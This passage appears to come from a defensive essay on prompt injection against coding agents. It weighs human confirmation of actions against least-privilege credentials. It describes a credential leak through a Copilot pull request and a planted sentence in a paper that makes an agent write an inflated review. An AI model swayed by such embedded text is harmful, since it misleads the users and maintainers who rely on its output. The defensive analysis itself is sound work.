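Asking a person to confirm consequential actions is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text. Before the agent changes the release process, the harness can ask the maintainer to confirm, whether the idea came from an assigned issue, a pasted report or a bot. The harness should use ordinary code to generate the question from the action itself, because a model describing the action might repeat the attacker's explanation of why the change is routine.

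GitHub requires a person to review Copilot's pull requests before merging them. This protects the project's code, but in Guan's attack the credentials were already public when the pull request appeared. To prevent that leak, the harness would have had to ask a person for approval before the agent pushed anything, which for a coding agent means asking on almost every run. People soon stop reading requests that come that often, so giving the agent only the credentials its task requires, as Fendley and colleagues advise, would have been a better defence in that case.

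Confirmation also can't catch an attack that involves no unusual action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to review a paper containing a sentence that says leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent writes too favourable a review. The user asked for a review and got one, so there is nothing to confirm. A stranger could similarly get an agent to overrate the urgency of an issue they filed, and a maintainer who passed the issue on in good faith would have no particular reason to doubt the result.
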